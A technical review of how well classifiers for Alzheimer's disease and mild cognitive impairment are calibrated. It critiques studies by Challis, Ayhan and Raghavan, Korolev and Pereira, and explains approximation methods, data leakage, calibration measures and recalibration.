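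### Functional scans of 116 people

In *Gaussian process classification of Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment*, Challis, Hurley and colleagues (2015) used functional MRI, which tracks blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. They scanned 27 patients with Alzheimer's, 50 with amnestic MCI (the form that mainly affects memory) and 39 healthy controls, who lay at rest with their eyes closed for 7 minutes and 20 seconds. They divided the brain into 82 regions and measured how much each region's activity varied and how closely it rose and fell with every other region's. This gave 3,403 numbers per person, to which they added age and mini-mental state examination score.

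That is far too many measurements for 116 people, so the program kept only the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most strongly related to the diagnosis in the training data. The researchers set aside ten people from each group. For each task, they used the others to choose among 16 versions of the classifier, then retrained the best version and tested it on the people they had set aside.

| Task | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity | AUC | Accuracy, tuned threshold |
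|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls or MCI | 75% | 100% | 50% | 0.70 | 75% |
| MCI or Alzheimer's | 80% | 70% | 90% | 0.89 | 90% |

On the first task the classifier recognised all ten patients with MCI, but it also labelled five of the ten controls as having MCI. On the second it classified 16 of 20 people correctly. The 90% in the last column corresponds to 18 of 20 correct, but the researchers got it by choosing the threshold that worked best on those same 20 people, so it probably overstates how well the classifier would do on new people.

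The paper's abstract reports 97% accuracy on the held-out test set for the second task. That can't be right, because with 20 people one wrong label gives 95% and none gives 100%. The closest figure in the body of the paper is 96%, which comes from the data used to choose the classifier, again with a tuned threshold. The paper also makes a smaller error in the first task, where it calls 75% significant at the 1% level (p = 0.006). Coin tosses would get at least 15 of 20 right about 2% of the time, and 0.006 is the chance of getting at least 16.

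The mini-mental score, which did not come from the scan, was the most influential measurement for telling MCI from Alzheimer's. Doctors diagnose dementia partly from cognitive performance, so the classifier used some of the same evidence as the doctors who made the reference diagnosis.

The SVMs did about as well, reaching up to 81% and 95% on the two tasks during classifier selection, against 78% and 93% for the Gaussian process versions the researchers chose. The main reason to prefer the Gaussian process was therefore its probabilities. Challis and colleagues call these potentially very useful in clinical decisions, but concede that estimating them accurately "would require many more training subjects".

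### Why so few patients are not enough

The shortage first affected training, where leaving out a single person could change which measurements the program kept. The classifier for controls and MCI used ten measurements at a time, but the versions trained with one person left out used 18 different measurements between them. A patient's probability could therefore depend on which 69 people were in the training set.

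The test set was also too small to show whether the probabilities were right. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier gives ten patients a probability of 80%. The standard error of the proportion who have the disease is

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 10) ≈ 0.13

or 13 percentage points. In about 11% of such groups all ten patients would have the disease, and in about 12% six or fewer would. A researcher who saw either result could not tell whether the classifier was miscalibrated or the group was unusual. Reducing the standard error to 5 points would take 64 patients with a stated probability of 80%, and as many again for each other probability of similar uncertainty. Challis and colleagues had 20 test patients per task for the whole range from 0 to 1.

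A rough check of calibration is still possible on the second task, where the classifier gave the correct diagnosis an average probability of 0.83. It got 16 labels right and 4 wrong, and no probability can exceed 1, so its average confidence in the labels it chose must have been between 83% and 97%. Only 80% of those labels were right, which is only weak evidence of overconfidence, because the standard error of that 80% is 9 points.

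Another problem was that the second classifier's training and test groups had different proportions of Alzheimer's patients. The training group had 40 people with MCI and 17 with Alzheimer's (30%), while half of the test group had Alzheimer's. If the classifier's probabilities were calibrated for the training group, a test patient given a 30% probability of Alzheimer's would have a 50% chance of having it. A 50% threshold would then miss too many Alzheimer's patients, which fits the classifier's sensitivity of 70% and specificity of 90%. The researchers could have corrected for this using only the group sizes, without tuning anything on the test patients.

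### The Laplace approximation and expectation propagation

The calculation itself can also make the probabilities inaccurate. Programs approximate the distribution of the hidden scores with a Gaussian, and the two usual ways of choosing that Gaussian can give quite different probabilities.

The Laplace approximation finds the most probable set of scores and centres a Gaussian on this peak, with a width set by how sharply the probability falls on either side. It works less well here because the distribution is asymmetrical. A diagnosis of Alzheimer's makes a very negative score almost impossible but barely distinguishes a high score from a very high one. The distribution therefore has a long tail on the high side, and its mean lies above its peak.

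Expectation propagation approximates the effect of each diagnosis separately. The program takes one patient at a time and replaces its current approximation for that patient's diagnosis with the exact sigmoid. It then calculates the mean and variance of the result and adjusts the approximation to match both. It cycles through all the patients until the approximations stop changing.

Suppose the model has one training patient, who has Alzheimer's, and that the prior variance of the score is 25. A new patient has an identical scan:

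| Method | Mean | Variance | Probability of Alzheimer's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 2.3 | 8.1 | 75% |
| Expectation propagation | 3.8 | 10.9 | 84% |
| Exact calculation | 3.8 | 10.9 | 85% |

With a referral threshold of 80%, a clinic would refer this patient only if its software used Laplace.

The gap can be much wider with hundreds of training cases, because the peak stays near zero while most of the distribution lies far from it. Kuss and Rasmussen, in *Assessing Approximations for Gaussian Process Classification*, trained classifiers to tell handwritten threes from fives. For one image, Laplace gave a probability of 18% and expectation propagation gave less than 0.1%. A long run of random sampling, which is slow but becomes exact, agreed with the lower figure. The two methods' error rates on this task were almost the same, at 2.27% and 2.21%.

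Kuss and Rasmussen also tested the methods on a data set of 200 crabs, where Laplace, expectation propagation and an SVM with a fitted curve each misclassified 2%. They then scored how informative the probabilities were about the right answers, on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Laplace scored 0.68, expectation propagation 0.91 and the SVM 0.05. The SVM scored so low because it gave some of its wrong answers probabilities close to 1.

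Nickisch and Rasmussen (2008), in *Approximations for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, compared more methods and found Laplace "strongly under-confident" when the true distribution was far from Gaussian. Two other approximations were overconfident. Expectation propagation nearly matched the sampling runs but took about ten times as long as Laplace, so they recommend it unless computing time is very limited.

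Challis and colleagues used expectation propagation, so they avoided the underconfidence caused by the Laplace approximation. But expectation propagation closely approximates the probabilities implied by the model, and those can still be miscalibrated.

### Half a million voxels and probabilities near 50%

Ayhan and Raghavan hoped that classifiers like theirs would support decisions where "there is a lack of access to an experienced physician". They used 755 ADNI scans from each of three groups: healthy people, patients with MCI and patients with Alzheimer's. Each scan had 510,340 voxels, the small blocks that make up a three-dimensional image.

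A Gaussian process with a linear kernel correctly distinguished Alzheimer's patients from healthy people in 92.7% of scans, compared with 89.2% for a linear SVM. The comparison slightly favoured the Gaussian process, which trained on 90% of the scans, while the SVM trained on 80% because it needed some to tune its settings. With a squared-exponential kernel, the Gaussian process's accuracy was only 83.3%, and its probabilities clustered around 50% even though most of its labels were correct.

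Ayhan and Raghavan mention the Laplace approximation as a possible cause of probabilities near 50%, but point out that the kernel can produce them even with expectation propagation, which they used for the 83.3% result. The kernel is the more likely cause. Small differences in half a million voxels, many of them irrelevant to Alzheimer's, add up to a large distance between whole scans, so almost every patient is far from the training data and the classifier gives a probability near 50%.

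To remedy this, they divided the brain into 68 slices or 150 cubes, gave each its own kernel and summed the kernels. Training could then reduce the weight of uninformative regions. The classifiers mostly relied on the lower part of the brain, where the disease begins. With slices, accuracy rose from 83.27% to 91.20%, and most probabilities moved closer to 0 or 1, which the paper calls "desirable for confident decisions".

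The remedy did not always work. When the task was to tell healthy people from those with MCI and the kernels covered slices, expectation propagation failed to finish on at least one part of the data, so the researchers switched to Laplace. Accuracy was 72.3%, about the same as with a single kernel. They attribute this to poor estimates from Laplace, but they also used Laplace when the kernels covered cubes and reached 87.3%, so Laplace cannot be the whole explanation.

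### Why confidence is no evidence of calibration

A classifier that gives probabilities of roughly 50% and is right 83% of the time is underconfident, at least for the scans in the test. Ayhan and Raghavan were therefore right to move its probabilities away from 50%, but they did not show that they moved them by the right amount. Their evidence is a set of histograms, which show how many scans received each probability but not, for example, how many of the scans given 95% came from people with Alzheimer's.

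At an accuracy of 91.2%, 88 of every 1,000 labels are wrong. An average confidence of about 91% would match that error rate, whereas an average of 98% would imply only 20 errors per 1,000 and would be badly overconfident. Most of the probabilities could lie near 0 or 1 in either case.

Probabilities are also easy to spread out. Multiplying every score by three before applying the sigmoid turns a probability of 60% into 77% and one of 80% into 98%, but leaves the labels, accuracy and AUC unchanged. A clinic that refers patients below 90% would no longer refer the patient who was at 80%, even though the classifier has no new information about that patient.

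Ayhan and Raghavan had enough scans to group the probabilities and compare them with the diagnoses, but the way they divided the scans between training and testing would probably have made that comparison misleading.

### Repeated scans of the same patients

The 755 Alzheimer's scans came from 200 patients, nearly four each. The researchers used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten parts and tests on each part after training on the other nine. They do not mention keeping each patient's scans in the same part.

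Their results suggest that they did not. Every sensitivity and specificity they report for a pair of groups is a rounded multiple of 1/750, as it would be if the data were split into ten parts with exactly 75 scans from each group. Patients had different numbers of scans, so keeping each patient's scans together would be very unlikely to produce such equal parts. The researchers almost certainly divided the data by scan. If a patient has four scans and each goes into a random part, the chance that none of the patient's other scans are in the training data when one is tested is about 1 in 1,000.

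The classifier can then succeed by recognising the person. The training scan most similar to a patient's scan is often another scan of the same patient, labelled with the diagnosis. *Quantifying Subject-Identity Variance in Spectral EEG Features* demonstrates this with brain-wave recordings from people with and without depression. The study trained a program to recognise individuals without showing it any diagnoses. Looking up the diagnosis of each person it recognised was enough to separate the two groups perfectly.

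The size of this effect, called data leakage, varies widely. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) reports that accuracy fell by about 8% on roughly 1,200 ADNI scans from 340 patients once the researchers kept patients separate. In *How You Split Matters*, Rumala (2023) found a much larger drop when a neural network sorted scans from 111 people into healthy, MCI and Alzheimer's. Accuracy was 97% when one person's scans could fall on both sides of the split and 67% when they could not. On 26 new people, the two versions reached 39% and 42%, compared with 33% for guessing. These were neural networks, and Rumala's sample was small, so neither drop can be subtracted directly from Ayhan and Raghavan's results. Their models' accuracy on new patients was probably lower than they reported, by an unknown amount.

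The problem was common at the time. Wen, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease*, reviewed 32 studies and found clear or possible leakage of some kind in about half. According to a 2026 review, *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer’s Disease*, studies that cut scans into slices or patches still rarely report keeping patients separate.

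Leakage also affects the probabilities. An earlier scan of the same person in the training data pulls the mean score towards the right diagnosis and reduces the variance, so the classifier becomes more confident. That confidence is justified for that person, but a clinic's new patients have no scans in the training data.

Repeated scans can cause overconfidence even for new patients, because the model treats each scan as a separate person. In the previous section's example, one training patient with Alzheimer's raised a similar new patient's probability of having the disease from 50% to 63%. If the training data contained four identical scans of that training patient, the probability would be 74%, although nobody else had been diagnosed.

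The cautious classifier's probabilities near 50% were too low for scans it labelled correctly 83% of the time. But if much of that accuracy came from recognising people it had seen in training, those probabilities may have been closer to the truth for new people. A calibration check on the same ten parts could not have settled this, because nearly all the Alzheimer's patients in each test would have had other scans in the training data.

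## A calibration check on 259 patients with mild cognitive impairment

Korolev, Symonds and Bozoki (2016), in *Predicting Progression from Mild Cognitive Impairment to Alzheimer's Dementia*, compared a classifier's probabilities with patients' later outcomes, which the two previous studies had not done. They trained the classifier on ADNI patients with MCI to predict progression within three years, and concluded that its probabilities "reliably reflect the actual risk". They also measured how much its accuracy rose when they kept only its confident predictions. Their calibration result is encouraging, but 259 patients are too few to rule out errors large enough to matter in a clinic.

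### Patients, data and classifier

The first phase of ADNI recruited 390 people with MCI. Korolev and colleagues used 259 of them, of whom 139 progressed within three years and 120 did not. The 120 included 13 people whose cognition had returned to normal, a group that Young left out.

In this sample 54% of patients progressed, against 33% in Young's. One possible reason is dropout. Someone who progresses after a year counts as progressing even if they then leave the study, but someone who is stable after a year counts as stable only if they stay for all three years. Dropout would therefore remove mostly stable patients from the sample.

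The researchers started with 787 measurements from each patient's first visit: 16 risk factors such as age and ApoE genotype, 170 scores from cognitive and functional assessments, 452 MRI measurements of brain anatomy and 149 measurements of proteins in blood plasma. Because each patient had only one record, the classifier could not succeed by recognising people it had seen in training, as Ayhan and Raghavan's probably did.

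The classifier is a close relative of a Gaussian process. It gives each patient one score for progressing and one for remaining stable, and each score is a weighted sum of the patient's similarities to the training patients. If d is the difference between the two scores, then for given weights

P(progression) = Φ( d / √2 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the sigmoid. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 76%. The program estimates the weights by Bayesian methods, so its probabilities also reflect uncertainty about them.

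The researchers tested the classifier with nested ten-fold cross-validation. Each time, they used only the nine training parts to choose which measurements to keep and how many, from 1 to 50, so the test patients did not influence the choice. They repeated the whole procedure with nine other divisions of the same 259 people.

### Accuracy and the most useful measurements

The accuracy in the table is the mean of sensitivity and specificity. The last column gives the concordance correlation coefficient, which the researchers used to test calibration. It equals 1 when predicted and observed risks agree perfectly.

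| Data | Accuracy | AUC | Concordance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plasma proteins | 53.2% | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Risk factors | 61.8% | 0.61 | not calculated |
| MRI | 69.1% | 0.76 | 0.91 |
| Cognitive and functional tests | 76.1% | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| All four, one kernel | 80.0% | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| All four, five kernels | 79.9% | 0.87 | 0.95 |

Korolev and colleagues chose the version in the last row as the best. Its sensitivity was 83.4% and its specificity 76.4%. It typically used only ten measurements. The ones it selected consistently were scores from two cognitive tests and a questionnaire about everyday activities, the volume of the left hippocampus, and the thickness of the cortex in two other left-side regions. A clinic could obtain all of these without PET or spinal fluid. Most of the accuracy came from the cognitive and functional tests, and adding the other data raised it by about four percentage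 points.

The AUC was higher than the 0.80 in Young's study. Korolev and colleagues suggest this is because they included cognitive tests and trained on patients with MCI. Training on these patients also helps with calibration, since Young trained on a different question and had to correct the probabilities afterwards.

The classifier identified 93.1% of the patients who progressed to dementia within six months but only 71.3% of those who progressed in the third year. Many of the patients it missed were therefore still some time away from dementia, and a clinic that repeated the assessment each year might identify them.

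### Ways to check probabilities against outcomes

Suppose a classifier gives 100 patients a 90% probability of progressing, another 100 a 60% probability, and another 100 a 20% probability. Three years later, 75 patients in the first group have progressed, 60 in the second and 25 in the third.

A **reliability diagram**, also called a calibration plot, shows predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed risk on the vertical axis. The middle group lies on the diagonal, where predicted and observed risk are equal. The group given 90% lies 15 percentage points below the diagonal and the group given 20% lies 5 above, so the classifier is overconfident at both ends. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) reviewed 32 performance measures and regard calibration plots with confidence intervals as the key tool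 for assessing calibration. Unlike a single number, the plot shows where the probabilities are wrong and in which direction.

Real probabilities rarely take just three values, so researchers have to group patients whose probabilities differ. Errors in opposite directions can then cancel within a group, and moving the group boundaries can change the plot. Fitting a smooth curve avoids grouping, but the curve depends on how much smoothing the researchers choose.

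The simplest check compares the **average predicted risk with the observed risk**. The classifier predicted 90 + 60 + 20 = 170 cases of progression and there were 160, so the ratio of observed to predicted cases was 0.94. This check detects probabilities that are too high or too low overall, but it can miss almost any other error. The ratio would still have been 0.94 if the classifier had given 20% to the first group and 90% to the third, though its predictions would have been useless. The check is more informative on new patients. When Van Calster and colleagues tested a model for ovarian cancer on 894 women from a later study, its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it had predicted.

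The **calibration slope** measures whether the probabilities are too spread out. It comes from fitting a line on the scale of log odds:

logit(observed risk) = a + b × logit(predicted risk), where logit(p) = ln( p / (1 − p) )

The slope b should ideally be 1. A lower value means that the probabilities are too close to 0 and 1, and a higher value means that they are not close enough. In the example, the slope is 0.62.

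However, a straight line can miss a curved relationship between predicted and observed rates of progression. If 95, 50 and 25 patients had progressed instead, the classifier would have predicted exactly the right total and the slope would be exactly 1, even though only half of the patients given a 60% probability had progressed. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 recent papers using the slope explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

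The **expected calibration error** is the average distance from the diagonal, weighted by the number of patients in each group:

ECE = (100 × 0.15 + 100 × 0 + 100 × 0.05) / 300 = 0.067

So the probabilities are wrong by 6.7 percentage points on average. The measure ignores the direction of the errors, so the alternative outcome of 95, 50 and 25 also gives 0.067. It also depends on the grouping. If all 300 patients were in one group, the errors would partly cancel and the result would be 0.033.

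The **Brier score** needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between each patient's probability p and outcome y, where y is 1 for progression and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

In the group given a probability of 90%, each of the 75 patients who progressed contributes 0.1² = 0.01, and each of the 25 who did not contributes 0.9² = 0.81, so the group's average is 0.21. The other two groups average 0.24 and 0.19, which makes the overall score 0.213, where lower is better. Changing the three probabilities to 75%, 60% and 25% reduces the score to 0.205.

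The reduction looks small because miscalibration accounts for only 0.008 of the original score. The other 0.205 arises because patients given the same probability have different outcomes. A classifier can therefore have a good Brier score and still be poorly calibrated. A program that gave everyone in the example 53.3%, the overall rate of progression, would be perfectly calibrated but score 0.249, worse than the overconfident classifier. The score also depends on prevalence. A program that gives everyone the average risk scores 0.25 where half the patients progress and 0.09 where a tenth do, so comparing Brier scores from different clinics can mislead.

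**Log loss** also scores each patient separately. It averages −ln(q), where q is the probability the classifier gave to what happened. A patient who stays stable after being given a 90% chance of progression adds 2.3 to the total, and one given 99.9% adds 6.9. Their Brier penalties are much closer, at 0.81 and 0.998. Log loss suits a clinic that acts on confident answers without checking them, but a handful of patients can dominate it, including patients whose reference diagnosis is wrong. A single error at 100% makes it infinite. Like the Brier score, it mixes calibration with discrimination.

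| Measure | Original probabilities | Corrected probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Observed / predicted cases | 0.94 | 1 |
| Calibration slope | 0.62 | 1 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.067 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.213 | 0.205 |
| Log loss | 0.632 | 0.599 |
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The results in the corrected column are too optimistic, because the correction uses the outcomes of the same 300 patients. A fair test would use other patients. The AUC does not change, because the correction leaves the patients in the same order.

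### Patients with the same probability and different risks

A classifier with a perfect reliability diagram can still give probabilities that are too high or too low for particular kinds of patient. The percentages in Korolev's paper imply that 92 of the 142 patients with at least one ε4 copy of the ApoE gene progressed (65%), compared with 47 of the 117 without one (40%). The best classifier did not consistently select ApoE among its measurements, so if it gives a patient with ε4 and a patient without it the same 54% probability of progression, the true risk may be higher for the first and lower for the second.

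The size of this error is unknown, because the gene's effect may already show in the patients' memory scores and hippocampal volumes. Korolev and colleagues found that accuracy was lower for people with ε4, and that it varied with age, sex and education. They warn against assuming that a model performs equally well for all patients. The Brier score and log loss get worse when probabilities are wrong for particular subgroups, but they don't show which ones. To find out, researchers need a separate reliability diagram for each subgroup, which requires even more patients.

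### An agreement coefficient of 0.95

To test calibration, Korolev and colleagues divided the predicted probabilities into intervals, compared predicted with observed risk in each, and plotted the result for the best classifier. They summarised the agreement with the concordance correlation coefficient:

concordance = 2 cov(x, y) / ( var(x) + var(y) + (mean of x − mean of y)² )

Here x is the predicted risk in each interval and y is the observed risk. This coefficient is 1 only if the points lie on the diagonal, whereas an ordinary correlation is 1 if they lie on any rising straight line. The best classifier scored 0.95.

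For comparison, the three groups of 100 patients give a coefficient of 0.93, even though a quarter of those given a 90% probability of progressing did not progress. The coefficient is high because errors of 15 points are small relative to the full range of the predictions, from 20% to 90%.

A classifier can score 0.95 even if it is overconfident throughout. Suppose the predictions fall into ten evenly spaced intervals, and 83% of the patients given a risk of 95% progress, as do 17% of those given a risk of 5%, with the rates for the other intervals on a straight line between these two. The coefficient is then 0.95, but a clinic that treated a stated risk of 5% as safe would be wrong about one in six of those patients.

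However, even a perfectly calibrated classifier would score only about 0.96 on a sample of this size, because predicted and observed risk would differ by chance in ten intervals of roughly 26 patients each. The result is therefore close to the best possible with so few patients, and it is consistent with both good calibration and moderate overconfidence.

The paper gives the coefficient as 0.95 ± 0.01. The ± 0.01 measures how much the result changed when the researchers divided the same 259 people differently, and a new sample of 259 could change it by more. The researchers picked this version of the classifier partly because it had the best coefficient, so its calibration on new patients is likely to be slightly worse.

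The plasma protein classifier, by contrast, had a coefficient of 0.10, which did not differ significantly from zero. It hardly did better than guessing, and it could have been well calibrated by giving everyone a probability near 54%. Instead, it typically used 40 proteins and had probably overfitted, meaning that it fitted chance patterns in the training patients. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) explains that overfitting usually makes estimated risks too high for patients at high risk and too low for those at low risk.

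### How many patients a calibration check needs

Dividing the 259 patients into ten equal groups gives about 26 in each. At a true risk of 80%, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, compared with 13 for the groups of ten in the previous section. A 95% confidence interval still extends about 15 points either way. Researchers would need four times as many patients, or about 1,000, to halve this uncertainty. Repeating the cross-validation ten times does not reduce it, because that adds no new patients.

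Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, used a simulation to show the problem. They took a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, assumed that its probabilities were exactly right, and generated 100 samples of 100 patients each. At a predicted risk of 90%, the observed risk on the resulting calibration curves ranged from about 60% to 100%.

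A common rule of thumb is that a test on new patients needs at least 100 people with the outcome and 100 without it, or 200 of each to draw a calibration curve. Korolev's sample, with 139 and 120, is large enough for the test but not for the curve. Riley and colleagues consider such rules too crude, because the right number also depends on how widely the probabilities are spread. For the covid-19 model, they calculated that 949 patients were needed. With that many, the simulated curves differed by 5 to 15 percentage points over most of the range, compared with 20 to 25 points for 233 patients, about as many as Korolev and colleagues had.

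A small sample also makes the expected calibration error too large on average, because the measure counts every departure from the diagonal as an error, including those due to chance. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier with 200 test cases and still found large errors. For ten groups of 26 patients with evenly spread probabilities, chance alone would produce an expected calibration error of about 0.06. We could therefore learn almost nothing about calibration from a result of 0.067 in Korolev's sample, although the same figure from three groups of 100 is good evidence of miscalibration.

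Roelofs and colleagues recommend groups with equal numbers of cases rather than intervals of equal width, because this reduces the bias. They also propose a version of the measure that chooses the number of groups from the data. They used both versions to pick the best of three recalibration methods for each of ten image classifiers. The standard version chose correctly for three classifiers and theirs for seven.

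Van Calster and colleagues (2019) consider it defensible, when a sample is small, to check only the average predicted risk and the calibration slope, which both use all the patients at once. In Korolev's study, the slope would have been more useful. The average predicted risk normally matches the observed rate when the test and training patients come from the same sample, so a match would have shown little.

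The Hosmer–Lemeshow test, a popular significance test, checks whether the groups differ from the diagonal by more than chance would explain. In a small sample, it often finds no significant difference even when the probabilities are poorly calibrated, and some researchers then wrongly report good calibration. The 2019 paper advises against using it.

### Answering only when the classifier is confident

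Korolev and colleagues also tested deferral, using the classifier's prediction only if the probability of progression was at least 70% or at most 30% and treating everyone in between as ambiguous. About 73% of patients received a prediction. For those patients, accuracy was 87.4%, compared with 79.9% when everyone was classified. Sensitivity rose from 83.4% to 91.7% and specificity from 76.4% to 83.2%.

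The paper does not give the accuracy for the other 27%, but the published figures are enough to estimate it. If r is that accuracy, then

0.73 × 87.4% + 0.27 × r = 79.9%

which gives r ≈ 60%. The calculation is approximate because the paper's accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity. It assumes that the classifier deferred similar proportions of the patients who progressed and those who did not.

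| Per 100 patients | Number | Accuracy | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 73 | 87.4% | 9 |
| Deferred | 27 | about 60% | 11 |
| All | 100 | 79.9% | 20 |

About a quarter of the patients received more than half of the wrong labels. The classifier's label was of little use for these patients, since predicting progression for everyone in the sample would have been right 54% of the time. Staff who see a probability between 30% and 70% therefore have good reason to ignore the label and look for other evidence.

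A clinic that deferred 27 of every 100 patients would avoid acting on about 11 wrong labels, but it would also refer 16 patients whose labels were right. Whether all the deferred patients benefit depends on what happens next, because a specialist cannot be certain at the first visit who will progress either. Korolev and colleagues suggest further tests for these patients, such as PET scans for amyloid. A clinic could then reserve expensive tests for the people most likely to need them.

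About nine of the 73 patients given an answer would still be labelled wrongly, and nothing in the output would show which ones. Some of those nine would be told they were unlikely to progress and would then develop dementia. The cut-offs of 70% and 30% also treat the two kinds of error as equally harmful, whereas a clinic might accept more referrals to miss fewer people who will progress.

The deferral figures provide a rough second check on calibration. A calibrated classifier that gives patients probabilities between 30% and 70% should label between 50% and 70% of them correctly, and the estimate of 60% fits. For the patients it did not defer, accuracy should be between 70% and 100%, so 87.4% fits too. But this second range is too wide to detect overconfidence. If the classifier's average confidence for those patients was 95%, an accuracy of 87.4% would mean it was overconfident, even though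 that figure is within the range.

Chen and colleagues recommend that studies report both calibration and how errors change as a classifier answers for more patients. Korolev and colleagues published both kinds of result a decade earlier.

### One research cohort

All the test patients came from the same phase of ADNI as the training patients and met the same entry criteria, and the scans followed a standard protocol. Cross-validation shows how the classifier performs on other patients like these. Korolev and colleagues say the next step should be a test on an independent data set.

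Patients in an ordinary clinic would be more varied. ADNI's first phase accepted people with MCI only if their impairment was mainly in memory, while a clinic also sees people whose main difficulty is with language or attention. Some of them will develop a different dementia, which this classifier cannot predict.

The rate of progression would probably be lower too. Korolev and colleagues assume that about 30% of patients with MCI progress within three years, compared with 54% in their sample. The difference has a large effect on how often a prediction of progression is right:

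| Predictions of progression that are right | 54% progress | 30% progress |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone answered | 80% | 60% |
| Only confident cases answered | 86% | 70% |

The researchers calculated the right-hand column, and the other column follows from the sensitivity and specificity they reported. In a clinic where 30% of patients progress, the classifier's probabilities would be too high unless someone corrected them for the lower prevalence. The classifier would be more reliable when it predicts that a patient will remain stable. In the same clinic, 8.5% of those predictions would be wrong if it answered for everyone, and 4.1% if it answered only when confident.

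Even a large and varied training sample doesn't guarantee calibration elsewhere. Van Calster and colleagues' 2019 paper describes a coronary artery disease model developed on 5,677 patients from 18 European and American centres. When other researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, its probabilities were too high overall and its calibration slope was only 0.63.

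## Recalibrated probabilities and prediction sets for the individual patient

If a classifier's probabilities are too high or too extreme, researchers can recalibrate them without retraining the classifier, by comparing its outputs with the outcomes of separate patients and adjusting the outputs to match. Alternatively, they can replace the single probability with a set of possible outcomes that has a guaranteed error rate. *Targeting the uncertainty of predictions at patient-level using an ensemble of classifiers* (Pereira, Cardoso and colleagues, 2020) compared both approaches on patients with MCI. The results show how misleading a classifier's own probabilities can be, but the guarantees the paper relies on are probably weaker than it suggests.

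### Patients, time window and classifiers

The study used cognitive test scores and demographic data but no scans. It covered 402 patients from a research cohort in Lisbon and 265 from the second phase of ADNI. Software selected the most useful measurements, 20 of 41 in Lisbon and 32 of 79 in ADNI.

A patient counted as progressing if a yearly visit within four years led to a diagnosis of Alzheimer's dementia, and as stable if the diagnosis was still MCI after four years or more. The researchers chose four years because it was the longest window that kept the two groups similar in size. The proportion who progressed was 44% in Lisbon and 46% in ADNI. These proportions depend partly on the choice of window, and the proportion in a particular clinic could be quite different.

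The researchers tested six classifiers: naive Bayes, a decision tree, logistic regression, a neural network and two SVMs. Naive Bayes treats every test result as independent evidence. Because cognitive tests overlap, it counts the same evidence several times and gives many patients a probability close to 0 or 1.

### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve to the scores s of patients whose outcomes are known:

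P(progression) = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

The program chooses the a and b that make those outcomes most probable. With a = 0.8 and b = −0.4, an SVM score of 0.1 becomes a probability of 42% and a score of 4 becomes 94%. The fit needs patients who were not in the training data, because a classifier separates its own training patients too well and the curve would come out too steep. Two numbers are few enough to estimate from a modest sample, but the correction can only take this one shape. (Temperature scaling, common for neural networks, adjusts a single number.)

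Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. Suppose eight separate patients are sorted from the lowest score to the highest:

| Patient | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressed | no | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Isotonic probability | 0% | 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

Patient 3 progressed and patient 4 did not, even though patient 4 had the higher score, so the program pools the two and gives both a probability of 50%. It does the same for patients 5 and 6, and stops once the probabilities never fall as the score rises. This method can correct a distortion of almost any shape, but it overfits small samples. Here a new patient with a score above all eight would get a probability of 100% based on two people.

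### Venn-ABERS prediction

Vovk and Petej (2012), in *Venn-Abers Predictors*, proposed running isotonic regression twice for each new patient. The program adds the patient to the sample first as someone who stayed stable and then as someone who progressed, and reports both results. If the new patient has the highest score, the first run pools them with two people who progressed and gives 67%. The second run gives 100%, so the program reports "67% to 100%" instead of 100%.

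If the sample had 80 patients in the same pattern, the 20 at the top would all have progressed. The lower probability would then be 20/21, or 95%, so the gap would shrink from 33 percentage points to 5. For this reason, *Self-Calibrating Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats the size of the gap as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

However, some unusual patients still get a narrow gap. Vovk and Petej's original method also retrains the classifier with each of the two labels, so the gap partly reflects how much the score depends on this one patient. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a version that does not retrain the classifier, so for a given score the gap depends only on the separate patients' scores and outcomes. Someone with a previous stroke whose score is common among the separate patients would get a narrow gap even if none of them had had a stroke.

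Venn-ABERS prediction guarantees that one of its two probabilities is perfectly calibrated if all the patients, old and new, come independently from the same population. But in the proof, the calibrated one is chosen according to the patient's real outcome, which nobody knows when the prediction is made. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the patient's own risk lies between the two numbers. Vovk and Petej, who proved the theorem, point out that even a program that uses no information about a patient can satisfy it. In Lisbon, where 175 of 402 patients progressed, such a program would give everyone a probability of 43.4% to 43.7%, a narrow range that is useless for telling patients apart.

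Pereira and colleagues merged the lower probability p₀ and the upper probability p₁ into one number, p₁ / (1 − p₀ + p₁), which is 75% for the patient above. *Random Forest Calibration* (2025) gives another formula, which yields 72%. Both are below the midpoint of 83%, so a wide gap between p₀ and p₁ makes the merged probability more cautious. But the guarantee does not hold for the merged number, and a doctor who receives only that number cannot see the gap.

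### How recalibration changed the answers in Lisbon

The paper uses histograms of right and wrong predictions to assess calibration and includes no reliability diagram or Brier score. Its accuracy figures still allow a rough check. The table shows the share of patients given a probability of at least 90% for one of the two outcomes, with sensitivity and specificity among those patients in brackets.

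| Method | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | SVM (Gaussian kernel) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's own probability | 90% (83%, 82%) | 41% (88%, 92%) | not a probability |
| Platt scaling | 0% | 4% (too few to judge) | 27% (82%, 93%) |
| Isotonic regression | 30% (79%, 90%) | 25% (84%, 91%) | 29% (82%, 91%) |
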